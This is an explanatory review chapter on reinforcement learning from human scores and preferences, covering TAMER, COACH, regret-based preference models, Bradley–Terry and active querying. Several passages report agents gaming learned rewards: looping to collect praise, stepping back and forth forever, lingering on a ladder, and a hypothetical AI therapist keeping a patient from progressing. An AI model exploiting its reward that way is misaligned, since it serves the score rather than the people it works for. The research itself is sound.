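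Fürnkranz and colleagues tried the same simulated treatment without the scores. The learner chose one of four drug doses each month for six months. Outcomes were compared by a rule that ranked survival above death and, between two survivors, preferred the outcome with no more toxicity and no larger tumour. If one patient had less toxicity and the other had a smaller tumour, neither outcome was preferred. Among 200 simulated patients, the learned policy led to fewer deaths than fixed or random doses. They didn't compare it with a policy trained on the original scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether discarding the scores improves treatment.

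### Asking people for a score

A less demanding way to get values is to have a person watch the learner and score what it does, but it is hard to know what the scores mean. Some early systems treated them as rewards to add up over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) notes that this often creates "positive reward cycles", in which the learner can keep earning praise by repeating a loop of actions instead of finishing the task.

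Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, interpret the trainer's scores differently. Their system, TAMER, assumes that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before scoring it. The learner therefore fits a model that predicts the trainer's score for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future scores, since that would count the long-term effects twice. Zhang and colleagues describe such a score as roughly the Q value of the policy the trainer has in mind. If that is right, people can supply the teacher's value function without test runs or a reward function.

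Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks. Trainers watched the learner on a screen and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. Nine people trained players of the puzzle game Tetris. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their learners cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best existing algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned almost nothing in the first hundred.

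Nineteen people trained a car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score each action, so TAMER spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. For the first five attempts, the learners they trained did better on average than a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts, and they did about as well afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

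These results show that ordinary people can train a learner quickly with scores, but are weak evidence that the scores measure worth. TAMER only needs its model to put the actions in the right order, and Knox and Stone acknowledged that with so little training the model may never reproduce the trainer's numbers. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but hadn't tested this.

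MacGlashan and colleagues did test it. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The trainers knew beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good", and had seen examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the best route.

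Each dog followed a script, behaving as described for two rounds and taking the roundabout route in the third. All trainers therefore saw the same first step in the third round, but their average scores for it were 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. If the trainers had used a fixed measure of the step's worth, they would have given it the same score regardless of the dog's earlier behavior.

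MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the scores people give are better modelled as advantages relative to the learner's current policy. The table applies both interpretations to the wide lane, for a learner that drives as well as the teacher except at the fork.

| What the learner usually does at the fork | Wide lane scored by the teacher's Q | Wide lane scored as an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Goes over the edge | 9 | 109 |
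| Takes the wide lane | 9 | 0 |
| Takes the narrow lane | 9 | −1 |

The dog study only partly fits the advantage model. The model predicts a score near zero when an alright dog repeats its usual route, but those dogs got the lowest average score. The only statistically significant difference was between the bad dogs' scores and the others. Perhaps trainers give credit for improvement at first, then compare the dog's route with the best one once it can avoid the green squares.

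COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the trainer's score in place of a calculated advantage. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The trainer can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it later, or stop giving feedback once the learner has the right habit. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that if the scores are advantages, the learner converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer has to estimate the learner's habits by watching it.

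They also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of COACH's developers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the systems would perform with ordinary users. In a separate test, a trainer used many quick rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. Because the single reward was small, TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still.

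Later work also weakened the case for COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback consists of advantages, and proposed a variant with a proof that it converges. People also differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which some trainers mostly rewarded good actions and others mostly punished bad ones. They also describe a study in which the meaning of a trainer's silence depended on the instructions.

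Having trainers compare actions removes one source of this variation, even if people compare no more reliably than they score. An advantage subtracts the same baseline from every action in a state, so the baseline cancels when a trainer compares two of them. In the table, the wide lane's score falls from 109 to −1, but the narrow lane's score is always 1 higher. The difference stays constant because the learner's driving after the fork doesn't change. If the learner can't drive the narrow lane, a trainer who takes that into account should prefer the wide one, then switch to the narrow one once the learner has improved.

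## What a stated preference says

A trainer who prefers the wide lane may mean that it is better for a learner that can't drive the narrow one, or that it is better for any driver. The stated preference is the same in both cases, so the developer has to assume one meaning before a learner can use the preference.

### What the teacher compares

A teacher can compare:

- actions in one state, as when a chess annotator prefers one move to another in the same position
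- states, as when the annotator prefers one position to another
- trajectories or segments, as when a rater watches two clips of a car on the mountain road and picks the better drive
- whole policies, as when a passenger who has ridden several times with two drivers says which one to hire

A comparison of actions holds only in the state where the teacher made it. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a website that shows a user two recommendations and records which one they pick. The pair shown can also affect what the user does next. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes comparisons of states as more informative than comparisons of actions and less work for the teacher, but most of the methods it covers compare trajectories.

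Comparing policies is harder than comparing trajectories, because a policy can produce many trajectories, each with some probability. Numerical returns can be averaged but an order over trajectories can't, so Fürnkranz and colleagues use stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every possible trajectory, it is at least as likely as the other to produce one at least as good. This definition works even when the teacher can't rank every pair of trajectories.

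A made-up example involves three cancer treatments. Everyone agrees that the first outcome in the table is the best and death is the worst, but the teacher can't rank the two outcomes in between.

| Outcome | Treatment X | Treatment Y | Treatment Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity, small tumour | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Low toxicity, large tumour | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| High toxicity, small tumour | 20% | 10% | 0% |
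| Death | 10% | 40% | 10% |

X dominates Y. Its chance of the best outcome is 50%, against 10% for Y. Its chance of an outcome at least as good as low toxicity with a large tumour is 70%, against 50% for Y, and its chance of one at least as good as high toxicity with a small tumour is 70%, against 20%. Neither X nor Z dominates the other, because X is more likely to produce the best outcome but Z has a 90% chance of low toxicity, against 70% for X. Since nothing dominates X or Z, both count as optimal. An action is optimal in a state if some optimal policy takes it there.

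Dominance can leave policies unranked even when the teacher can rank every outcome. Suppose one car takes the narrow lane on 99 of 100 runs and goes over the edge on the other, while a second car always takes the wide lane. Neither policy dominates because the first car is more likely to achieve the best outcome but also more likely to end in disaster.

### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose an agent is 10 steps from a goal and each step gives a reward of -1. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Most people would say the first is better, but their reason for preferring it matters.

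The most common assumption is that the teacher prefers the segment with the higher *partial return*, which is the total reward within the segment. Both segments here have a partial return of −2, so under this assumption the teacher is equally likely to prefer either one.

Another possibility is that the teacher prefers the segment with less *segment regret*, the amount by which it falls short of optimal behaviour. In a task without chance, this is

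segment regret = V\*(first state) − (return within the segment + V\*(last state))

where V\* is the state value under an optimal policy. Here V\* is minus the number of steps to the goal. Going towards the goal has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and going away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The teacher should clearly prefer the segment that goes towards the goal.

The teacher might also imagine taking over where each segment ends and compare the total rewards. For a single action, this total is the teacher's Q, which Sekhari and colleagues assume the teacher compares. If the teacher walks straight to the goal, the totals are −10 and −14, which give the same order and gap of 4 as regret. The table adds two cases where the order differs.

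| Segments | Partial return | Segment regret | Total if the teacher carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away, both from 10 steps off | −2 and −2: tie | 0 and 4: towards | −10 and −14: towards |
| The same, with a shortcut that the teacher doesn't know | −2 and −2: tie | 4 and 0: away | −10 and −14: towards |
| Towards from 20 steps off, or away from 5 steps off | −2 and −2: tie | 0 and 4: towards | −20 and −9: away |

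In the middle row, the shortcut starts two steps behind the agent and reaches the goal in three more, so walking away from the goal is optimal. A teacher who doesn't know about the shortcut can't answer according to the true regret. In the last row, regret measures how well the agent acted from where it started, whereas the total also depends on how close to the goal it started. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a version of this total called the "bootstrapped return".

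Partial return and regret differ further when outcomes depend on chance. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000 loses 0.9 on average. A segment in which someone buys the winning ticket has a partial return of 999, but its regret is still 0.9, because the full definition of regret adds up how far each action's Q falls below the best available Q, whatever the outcome.

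If nothing is random and both segments run from the same starting state to the end of the task, all three meanings agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which simulates human answers, uses full trajectories partly for this reason. However, a learner has more trouble working out which steps in a long trajectory made it better.

### Which meaning fits people's answers

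*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared partial return with segment regret using preferences from people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each ordinary move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The subjects then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments from a 10-by-10 map. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task or who preferred hitting a sheep left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

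The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate the return and regret of every segment and see which predicted people's answers better. They measured the average log loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the answers people gave. Always guessing 50% scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Regret did better, but neither predicted individual answers well.

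A more direct test used pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the segment in which the value of the van's state improved more from start to end. If they had cared only about the reward within the segments, the values of the starting and ending states should have made no further difference.

Regret also helped when Knox and colleagues trained policies on the answers. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually still did slightly better. The researchers had even collected a second batch of answers solely to help partial return, which did worse than a random policy without them.

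This is good evidence against partial return as a description of how people judge short segments, at least in a game whose rewards they have just learned. It doesn't show whether people judge a segment by its decisions or by its luck, since nothing in the delivery task was random. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that their training and how the question is asked can influence which one they do.

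Partial return has a theoretical weakness too. Suppose each step in the earlier example gave a reward of 1 instead of −1. Every two-step segment on the way to the goal would then have a return of 2 instead of −2, so any two would still tie. But the best policy would now be to walk around forever without reaching the goal. A learner that assumes partial return can't distinguish these two tasks by comparing segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret do identify the best policies. Still, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains attractive because it simplifies learning a reward function and much existing research builds on it.

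### Mistaking a learned advantage for a reward

If people answer according to regret, developers who assume partial return misinterpret their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The learner finds a number for each action such that the totals reproduce the teacher's answers, then treats those numbers as rewards, although they are estimates of advantages relative to an optimal policy. In the 10-step example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

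If the learner gets these numbers exactly right, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state gets 0 and the others get less, so an agent that maximises the sum takes the best action every time. The agent can also learn faster, because each number already reflects the action's long-term effects.

Comparing segments of equal length doesn't determine where zero is on the scale. If a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, which fit the teacher's answers equally well. An agent that adds up these new scores as rewards can gain 1 by stepping forward and back, so it does this forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest score in each state still walks to the goal.

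Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the numbers in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, and performance differed in 75. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which way would do better from whether the agent could gain net reward by going round in a loop and whether the best policy ended the task. Including segments that continued after the task was over, with no further reward, helped because it pushed the best action's number in each state closer to 0, but it didn't completely remove the problem.

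The analysis also suggests why comparisons work so well for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the reply with the highest score, without adding up scores over the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply affects what the user says next. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

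Confusing reward with *state* value can do much more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a teacher who judges segments by their bootstrapped return, and a learner that assumes the teacher uses partial return and attaches its rewards to states. The learner ends up rewarding states that merely lead to something good. An advantage penalises an agent for turning back, but a reward attached to a promising state rewards the agent again for every step it stays there.

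Their example has three states: a waiting area with a reward of 0, a halfway point with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the waiting area, the agent can try to reach the halfway point but rarely succeeds. From the halfway point, it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting area. If the goal's reward is 100 and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step.

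Now suppose the learned reward for the halfway point is 5 instead of −1. Staying there earns a learned reward of 5 per step, while moving on earns an average of only 1.03 because the agent then spends most of its time waiting. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing reward with value to any fixed degree has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a learner given unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same state would learn the state values as rewards.

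The theorems about harm apply only to this three-state example, but something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. The therapist gets a reward for asking a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, because this is a good first step. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist might keep asking for one minute and never build up to longer periods.

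### The Bradley–Terry model

Each of these meanings gives an option a numerical worth, w. The developer must also assume how differences in worth affect the teacher's answers. A *link function* F turns the difference into a probability:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = F(w_A − w_B)

F normally rises with the difference, equals one half when the difference is 0, and makes the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the logistic function:

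P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_A − w_B)))

The learner trains a reward model by looking for the scores that make the teacher's recorded answers most probable. The model that converts scores into probabilities is still common. For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies it to whole trajectories.

If regret measures a segment's worth, the gap of 4 in the 10-step example means that the teacher chooses the segment going towards the goal 98% of the time. At the fork, the gap of 1 between the narrow and wide lanes means that the teacher chooses the lane with less regret 73% of the time, the same percentage as for the driver with β = 1. Developers either include a parameter like β for the teacher's reliability or let the size of the scores account for it.

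The model assumes that every option has a place on a single scale. If a doctor who can't rank the two cancer patients' outcomes has to choose, and picks each half the time, the model infers that they are equally good. If the first patient's toxicity is then reduced slightly, and the doctor prefers the improved outcome to the original 90% of the time, the model predicts that the doctor will also prefer it to the second patient's outcome 90% of the time. A doctor who still chooses equally often between the improved outcome and the second patient's isn't using a single scale. Wirth and colleagues describe a common simplification that rules out such cases by assuming that the teacher strictly prefers one of any two trajectories.

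Some methods, such as the one in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also assume that a trajectory's worth is the sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs, so only the number of times each pair occurs matters. A passenger who minds a frightening moment more at the end of a drive than at the beginning doesn't fit this assumption unless the state includes how much of the drive is left.

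A single scale also implies transitivity. If the teacher prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the teacher will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But a driver might take the shorter of two routes unless they differ by less than a minute, and then take the prettier one. Suppose three routes take 10, 10.6 and 11.2 minutes, and each longer route is prettier. The driver prefers the 11.2-minute route to the 10.6-minute one, and the 10.6-minute route to the 10-minute one, but prefers the 10-minute route to the 11.2-minute one. No set of scores can reproduce these answers. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are all the same, so the model gives each choice a 50% probability even though the driver is perfectly predictable.

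Finally, the model assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. At the fork, the gap between the wide lane and the edge is 109, so the teacher should almost never choose the edge. But a real rater sometimes gets distracted and presses the wrong key. If this happens once in 100 comparisons, however obvious the answer, a learner that sees many comparisons of this pair will estimate the gap as ln 99, or about 4.6, rather than 109. The size of the gap may also have little to do with how hard it is to see. One chess move may win and another lose, but a beginner who can't see 20 moves ahead might still pick between them at random.

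A different link function can handle the wandering rater. The proof by Knox and colleagues that answers based on regret identify the best policies works with any link function, logistic or not, that makes the segment with less regret win more than half of the comparisons and segments with equal regret tie. The learner must use the same link function as the teacher. Changing the link function doesn't help with the beginner, whose answers contain no information about which move is better.

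### Preferences, choices, welfare and values

A correct model of the teacher's answers does not necessarily capture the reasons for them. A choice is an action, and it can have several explanations. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. A stated preference can answer a narrower question, such as which food tastes better, and can concern options that Alice will never face. But if the assistant only asks which meal is better, her answer is as ambiguous as her choice.

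*Welfare* is how well someone's life goes. The people in the delivery study judged how well an imaginary van had done. Their own lives were no better if it avoided the sheep, so their answers were evidence about good driving rather than about their own welfare. When a rater compares two pieces of advice for someone else, the welfare that matters is the other person's, and the rater may misjudge it.

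A person's *considered values* are the ones they would hold after careful thought. A passenger who is late for a train may prefer the drive that squeezes past a cyclist, then decide that evening that it was wrong. Both judgements are sincere, but if the passenger rates the drives while still in the car, the learner will be trained to squeeze past cyclists.

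## Learning from comparisons of single actions

When a teacher compares two actions in the same state, both start equally far from the goal, so the teacher can't prefer one just for its starting point. The preference still depends on who the teacher imagines acting afterwards, because later actions also affect the outcome. Researchers have built methods that assume this is the learner, the teacher or an ideal agent.

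### Ranking actions with trial runs

In the method that Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed in 2012, the learner itself carries on after each action. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, and it works in rounds:

1. The simulator starts from a sample state, takes one of the actions and then follows the learner's current policy to the end. It does this several times for each action.
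2. The algorithm compares the runs that began with different actions. If one action did significantly better than another, it records a preference for that action in that state.
3. A *label ranker* trains on the recorded preferences. This is a program that takes a description of a state and puts all the actions in order, even in states where no runs started.
4. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in every state, and the next round begins with that policy.

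As long as the learner often falls off the narrow lane, runs through that lane end badly, so the ranker puts the wide lane first.

The first case study compared the preference method with an older one, by Lagoudakis and Parr, that trains on the single best action in each state. The older method records an example only when one action is significantly better than all the others. If a few noisy runs at the fork didn't distinguish 10 from 9, it would discard the state, even though both lanes are clearly better than the edge. The preference method would record both of those comparisons.

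The tasks were to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Both usually have three actions, but Fürnkranz and colleagues also used versions with up to 17 by dividing the available force more finely. The table gives the share of sampled states that produced any training data.

| Task | Older method | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
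| Pole, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the older method found a good policy less often, while the preference method's best success rate hardly changed. A control version trained the same label ranker only on comparisons that involved a clearly best action. It also did worse than the preference method, so the improvement came from the comparisons among lower-ranked actions, not from the ranker.

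Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state, which is closer to what a person would do. For the same number of preferences, this worked about as well but needed more simulation. Running five actions in one state can produce 10 preferences, whereas getting one preference from each of 10 states means running 20 actions.

The other case study was the simulated cancer treatment without numerical scores. For each pair of doses, the algorithm ran 10 pairs of treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. Higher fixed doses left smaller tumours but were more toxic. Varying the fixed dose across patients could have beaten random dosing on both measures, but could not have beaten the learned policy on both. The learned policy's lower death rate was statistically significant.

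Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the theoretical question of when correct preferences between actions in each state produce the best overall policy. They had no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which Q-learning uses to pass information about rewards from one state back to the states before it.

### Asking only while the best action is in doubt

A person can't answer thousands of questions as easily as a simulator can, so it matters which questions the learner asks. The simplest setting for studying this choice is dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly tries two options and is told which one won. In the contextual version, the learner first sees a state, so the best option can differ from round to round. The learner still makes only one decision per round, and that decision doesn't affect which state comes next.

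Sekhari and colleagues designed an algorithm called AURORA for this problem. The learner starts with a class of *preference functions*. Each function is a guess about how much better any action is than any other in every state, and the link function turns this difference into the probability of the teacher's answer. In each round:

1. The learner sees a state and considers every preference function that is still consistent with the teacher's answers.
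2. It lists the actions that at least one of these functions ranks first.
3. If the list contains only one action, the learner takes it without asking.
4. Otherwise the learner picks two actions from the list, asks the teacher to compare them and updates its set of consistent functions.

Because the teacher's answers can be wrong, a function can count as consistent without matching all of them. The learner makes a running prediction for each pair it asks about, and it keeps every function whose total squared distance from those predictions stays below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the true function very probably stays in the set. At first, the learner picks pairs from the list at random. Once its estimated losses pass a limit, it favours the actions that look best.

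Suppose three functions remain at the fork, with the orders narrow–wide–edge, wide–narrow–edge and narrow–edge–wide. The list contains only the two lanes, so the learner asks about those. After enough answers in favour of the narrow lane, it drops wide–narrow–edge and stops asking, since both remaining functions put the narrow lane first. This saves questions, but the learner does not find out whether the wide lane is better than the edge, so it has to ask again if a rockfall closes the narrow lane.

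Algorithmic regret here adds up how far both of the chosen actions fall short of the best one in each round. After N rounds, leaving out logarithms and factors such as the number of actions, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

algorithmic regret ≲ min(√N, d/Δ)

comparisons asked ≲ min(N, d²/Δ²)

The *gap* Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any state. The *eluder dimension* d measures how much there is to learn. It is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which no answer can be predicted from the earlier ones. If preferences depend on a weighted sum of ten features, d is around ten, because a few answers determine the weights for every state. But d grows with the number of states when preferences in different states are unrelated.

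The proof shows why the learner can eventually stop asking for comparisons. If two actions are still on the list, some remaining function ranks the wrong one first, so it must be wrong about a difference by at least Δ. Each answer about such a pair helps to rule that function out, and d limits how many times a new error of this size can occur. The limit on the number of comparisons therefore hardly depends on N, although halving Δ can quadruple it. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that no algorithm's worst-case dependence on N and Δ can be much better. An earlier algorithm by Saha and Krishnamurthy has the same √N bound on regret but asks a question in every round.

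The ceiling can be very high. The theory requires all differences to lie between −1 and 1, which at the fork means dividing the teacher's values by 110. Δ is then 1/110, and 1/Δ² is 12,100. If the edge were not an option, Δ would be 1. The edge also weakens the guarantee through the link function, which is nearly flat for large differences if the teacher almost never picks the edge. The factors left out of the bounds grow rapidly as the link function flattens. One disastrous option can therefore make the guarantee almost worthless, even when the choice is easy.

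### From one decision to many

For tasks with T steps, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step and call the result AURORAE. The teacher compares actions by its own Q-function. Whenever the learner asks about two actions, it then takes one of them at random, with equal probability.

The coin toss can be dangerous when the learner is driving. If the edge is still on the list, the learner may ask about it, be told that the wide lane is better, and go over the edge anyway. Following the teacher's answer would be safer, since the teacher is right more often than not. The guarantee limits how often such mistakes happen over many attempts, but it doesn't prevent the first one.

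The proof starts from the equation behind AggreVaTe, with rewards in place of costs:

teacher's return − learner's return = the sum over all steps of the average of V(s) − Q(s, a)

V and Q are again the teacher's, and a is the learner's action. Let a\* be the action with the highest teacher's Q in state s. Then

V(s) − Q(s, a) = [Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a)] − [Q(s, a\*) − V(s)]

The bracket with Q(s, a) in it is the learner's shortfall at that step, which AURORA keeps small. The bracket with V(s) is what the teacher loses by not taking the action that it ranks first. Adding everything up over N attempts at the task gives

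algorithmic regret ≲ T × min(√N, d/Δ) − Adv

comparisons asked ≲ T × min(N, d²/Δ²)

Algorithmic regret is now the teacher's return minus the learner's, summed over the attempts. Adv is the sum of the teacher's own losses in the states the learner visits, and it can't be negative if the teacher and learner have the same actions.

The learner can surpass its teacher in this way. If the teacher takes the wide lane out of habit but prefers the narrow one when asked, Adv grows by 1 on every attempt. The loss from learning grows no faster than √N, so after enough attempts the learner outperforms the teacher. DAgger has no comparable guarantee, no matter how poor the teacher is, even though its teacher specifies the action directly. As with AggreVaTe, the learner finds only improvements that would help if the teacher took over immediately afterwards.

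Sekhari and colleagues say that their worst-case bound is similar to AggreVaTe's, although their teacher supplies neither actions nor rewards. Comparisons are enough to find the action with the highest Q. But AggreVaTe measures Q by letting the teacher finish the task, whereas AURORAE relies on the teacher to predict the result. Each answer gives AURORAE less information but requires a harder judgement from the teacher. AggreVaTe's guarantee also covers learners that can't match the best actions, through the term ε_class, which AURORAE's guarantee lacks.

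Sekhari and colleagues gave only theoretical results and left practical versions to future work. Keeping track of every consistent function is feasible for some simple classes, but not for a large neural network.

### When the assumptions fail

AURORAE's learner must be given the link function in advance. An error only in the teacher's assumed reliability may be harmless, because a learner that assumes the teacher is twice as reliable as it really is halves all its estimates of the gaps, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. An error in the shape of the link function is more serious. If the teacher sometimes presses the wrong key and the link function doesn't account for this, the learner underestimates large gaps much more than small ones. When a single formula covers many states, adjusting it for one distorted gap can put the wrong action first in another state.

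The learner's class of functions also has to contain the true one. If it doesn't, the teacher's answers may rule out every function that ranks the right action first. The learner then takes the wrong action and stops asking, because the remaining functions all agree. A more flexible class makes this less likely, but it usually has a larger d and needs more questions. Systematic mistakes by the teacher cause the same problem, since the theory assumes that wrong answers are independent and that more questions will correct them.

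Transitivity is an extra assumption only if the teacher compares something other than Q values. For the driver who weighs travel time against scenery, each route loses to some other route, so AURORA has no best action to find. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm doesn't assume transitivity.

The assumption about who acts next is the hardest to check. A teacher who drives nearly perfectly gives the same answers whether they imagine themselves or an ideal driver taking over. But a teacher who imagines the learner continuing to drive will give different answers as the learner improves. AURORAE keeps old answers indefinitely, so it would treat the change as noise or discard the true function.

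Even a teacher who fits the theory can mislead the learner, because the teacher's preferences are based on the same Q values that mislead AggreVaTe. In Ross and Bagnell's example of two roads, the learner follows these preferences into the narrow lane and reaches a bend where every turn its car can make takes it over the edge.

The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the teacher and learner have the same actions. Without that assumption, Adv can be negative. At the bend, the teacher's state value is 10 and the learner's best action has a value of −100, so Adv falls by 110 on each attempt. The 2012 method handles the bend better because the learner finishes the trial runs itself.

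### How much one comparison tells the learner

A comparison usually gives the learner less information than a label that names the best action. Naming the best of 64 actions conveys up to 6 bits, while choosing between two conveys at most 1. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, compared the two signals on the same tasks. A simulated model car followed a path through a house, choosing among 64 short trajectories at each step. Teachers programmed to keep it away from doors, stairs or chairs stepped in whenever its choice was bad enough. A teacher either named the best trajectory or compared the car's choice with a random alternative.

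Labels consistently needed the fewest corrections, as expected when the teachers are programs that can find the best of 64 trajectories without effort. A person might answer several comparisons in the time it takes to find the best trajectory, but Schmittle and colleagues didn't measure how long people take. Random alternatives also make poor comparisons, since many will be obviously bad.

Better questions can make up some of the difference. AURORA leaves out actions that can't be the best, but it ignores how much is at stake, so it may keep asking about two lanes that are almost equally good. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, designed a robot that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption. Before meeting its user, the robot learns action values for many versions of a task, such as pushing a cup to different places. It then keeps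 a probability for each version and updates the probabilities with the user's answers. Myers and colleagues assume that the user compares actions as if the robot would act ideally from then on.

For each pair of actions, the robot estimates how much its expected return would rise if the user said which was better. Suppose that, by its estimates, the user is equally likely to value the narrow lane at 10 and the wide lane at 9, or the reverse. Without an answer, either lane has an expected return of 9.5. A reliable answer would let the robot choose the lane worth 10, so the question is worth 0.5. If the values were instead 10 and −100, or the reverse, the expected return would be −45 without an answer and 10 with a reliable one, so the question would be worth 55. With a threshold of 1, the robot would ask only in the second case.

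In a simulated motorway with five possible actions, this robot scored higher and asked fewer questions than a robot that asked at random times and another that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action. The calculation assumes that the robot will ask no more questions on that run, so it overvalues asking now when the robot could just as well ask later. The user's answers also only select one of the reward functions that the developers wrote beforehand, so users can't express a preference that the developers didn't anticipate.

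### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so there are infinitely many actions to compare. Dividing the range into steps works for one wheel, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million actions. AURORA's bounds grow with the number of actions, and the label ranker of Fürnkranz and colleagues needs a classifier for every pair of actions.

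*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison between two actions leaves most of a continuous range of actions unconstrained. Suppose a car steers 20° to the left and the teacher says that 5° to the right would be better. A flexible policy can satisfy this preference by making angles near 5° right slightly more likely than angles near 20° left, while giving most of the probability to hard right turns, which the teacher hasn't compared with anything.

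To fix this, they treat each correction as marking out a region of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, the region contains every action closer to the teacher's suggestion than to the robot's choice. Here it includes every angle to the right of 7.5° left. If the car then turns 60° right and the teacher again suggests 5° right, the new region is every angle to the left of 32.5° right. Together, the two corrections leave the angles between 7.5° left and 32.5° right. The policy is trained to put its probability inside such regions. This method learns more from each correction because it assumes that a best action lies on the teacher's side of the boundary, which a comparison alone doesn't imply.

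Li and colleagues tested a version with narrower regions on four simulated robot tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and lifting an object with two arms. With accurate corrections, it succeeded 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. A method that only trained the policy to rate the teacher's action above the robot's succeeded 44% of the time on the block task and never on the other three.

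The objection applies mainly to policies that can spread their probability over several separate regions. Li and colleagues accept that comparisons can be enough for a simpler policy whose actions follow a bell curve of fixed width. Such a policy can only satisfy a comparison by moving the centre of the curve closer to the preferred action, and the rest of the curve moves with it. Their experiments also used a programmed teacher that supplied the better action. A person who can only choose between two of the robot's suggestions gives the robot less information, because the preferred suggestion may still be far from a good action.

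## Learning from comparisons of whole behaviours

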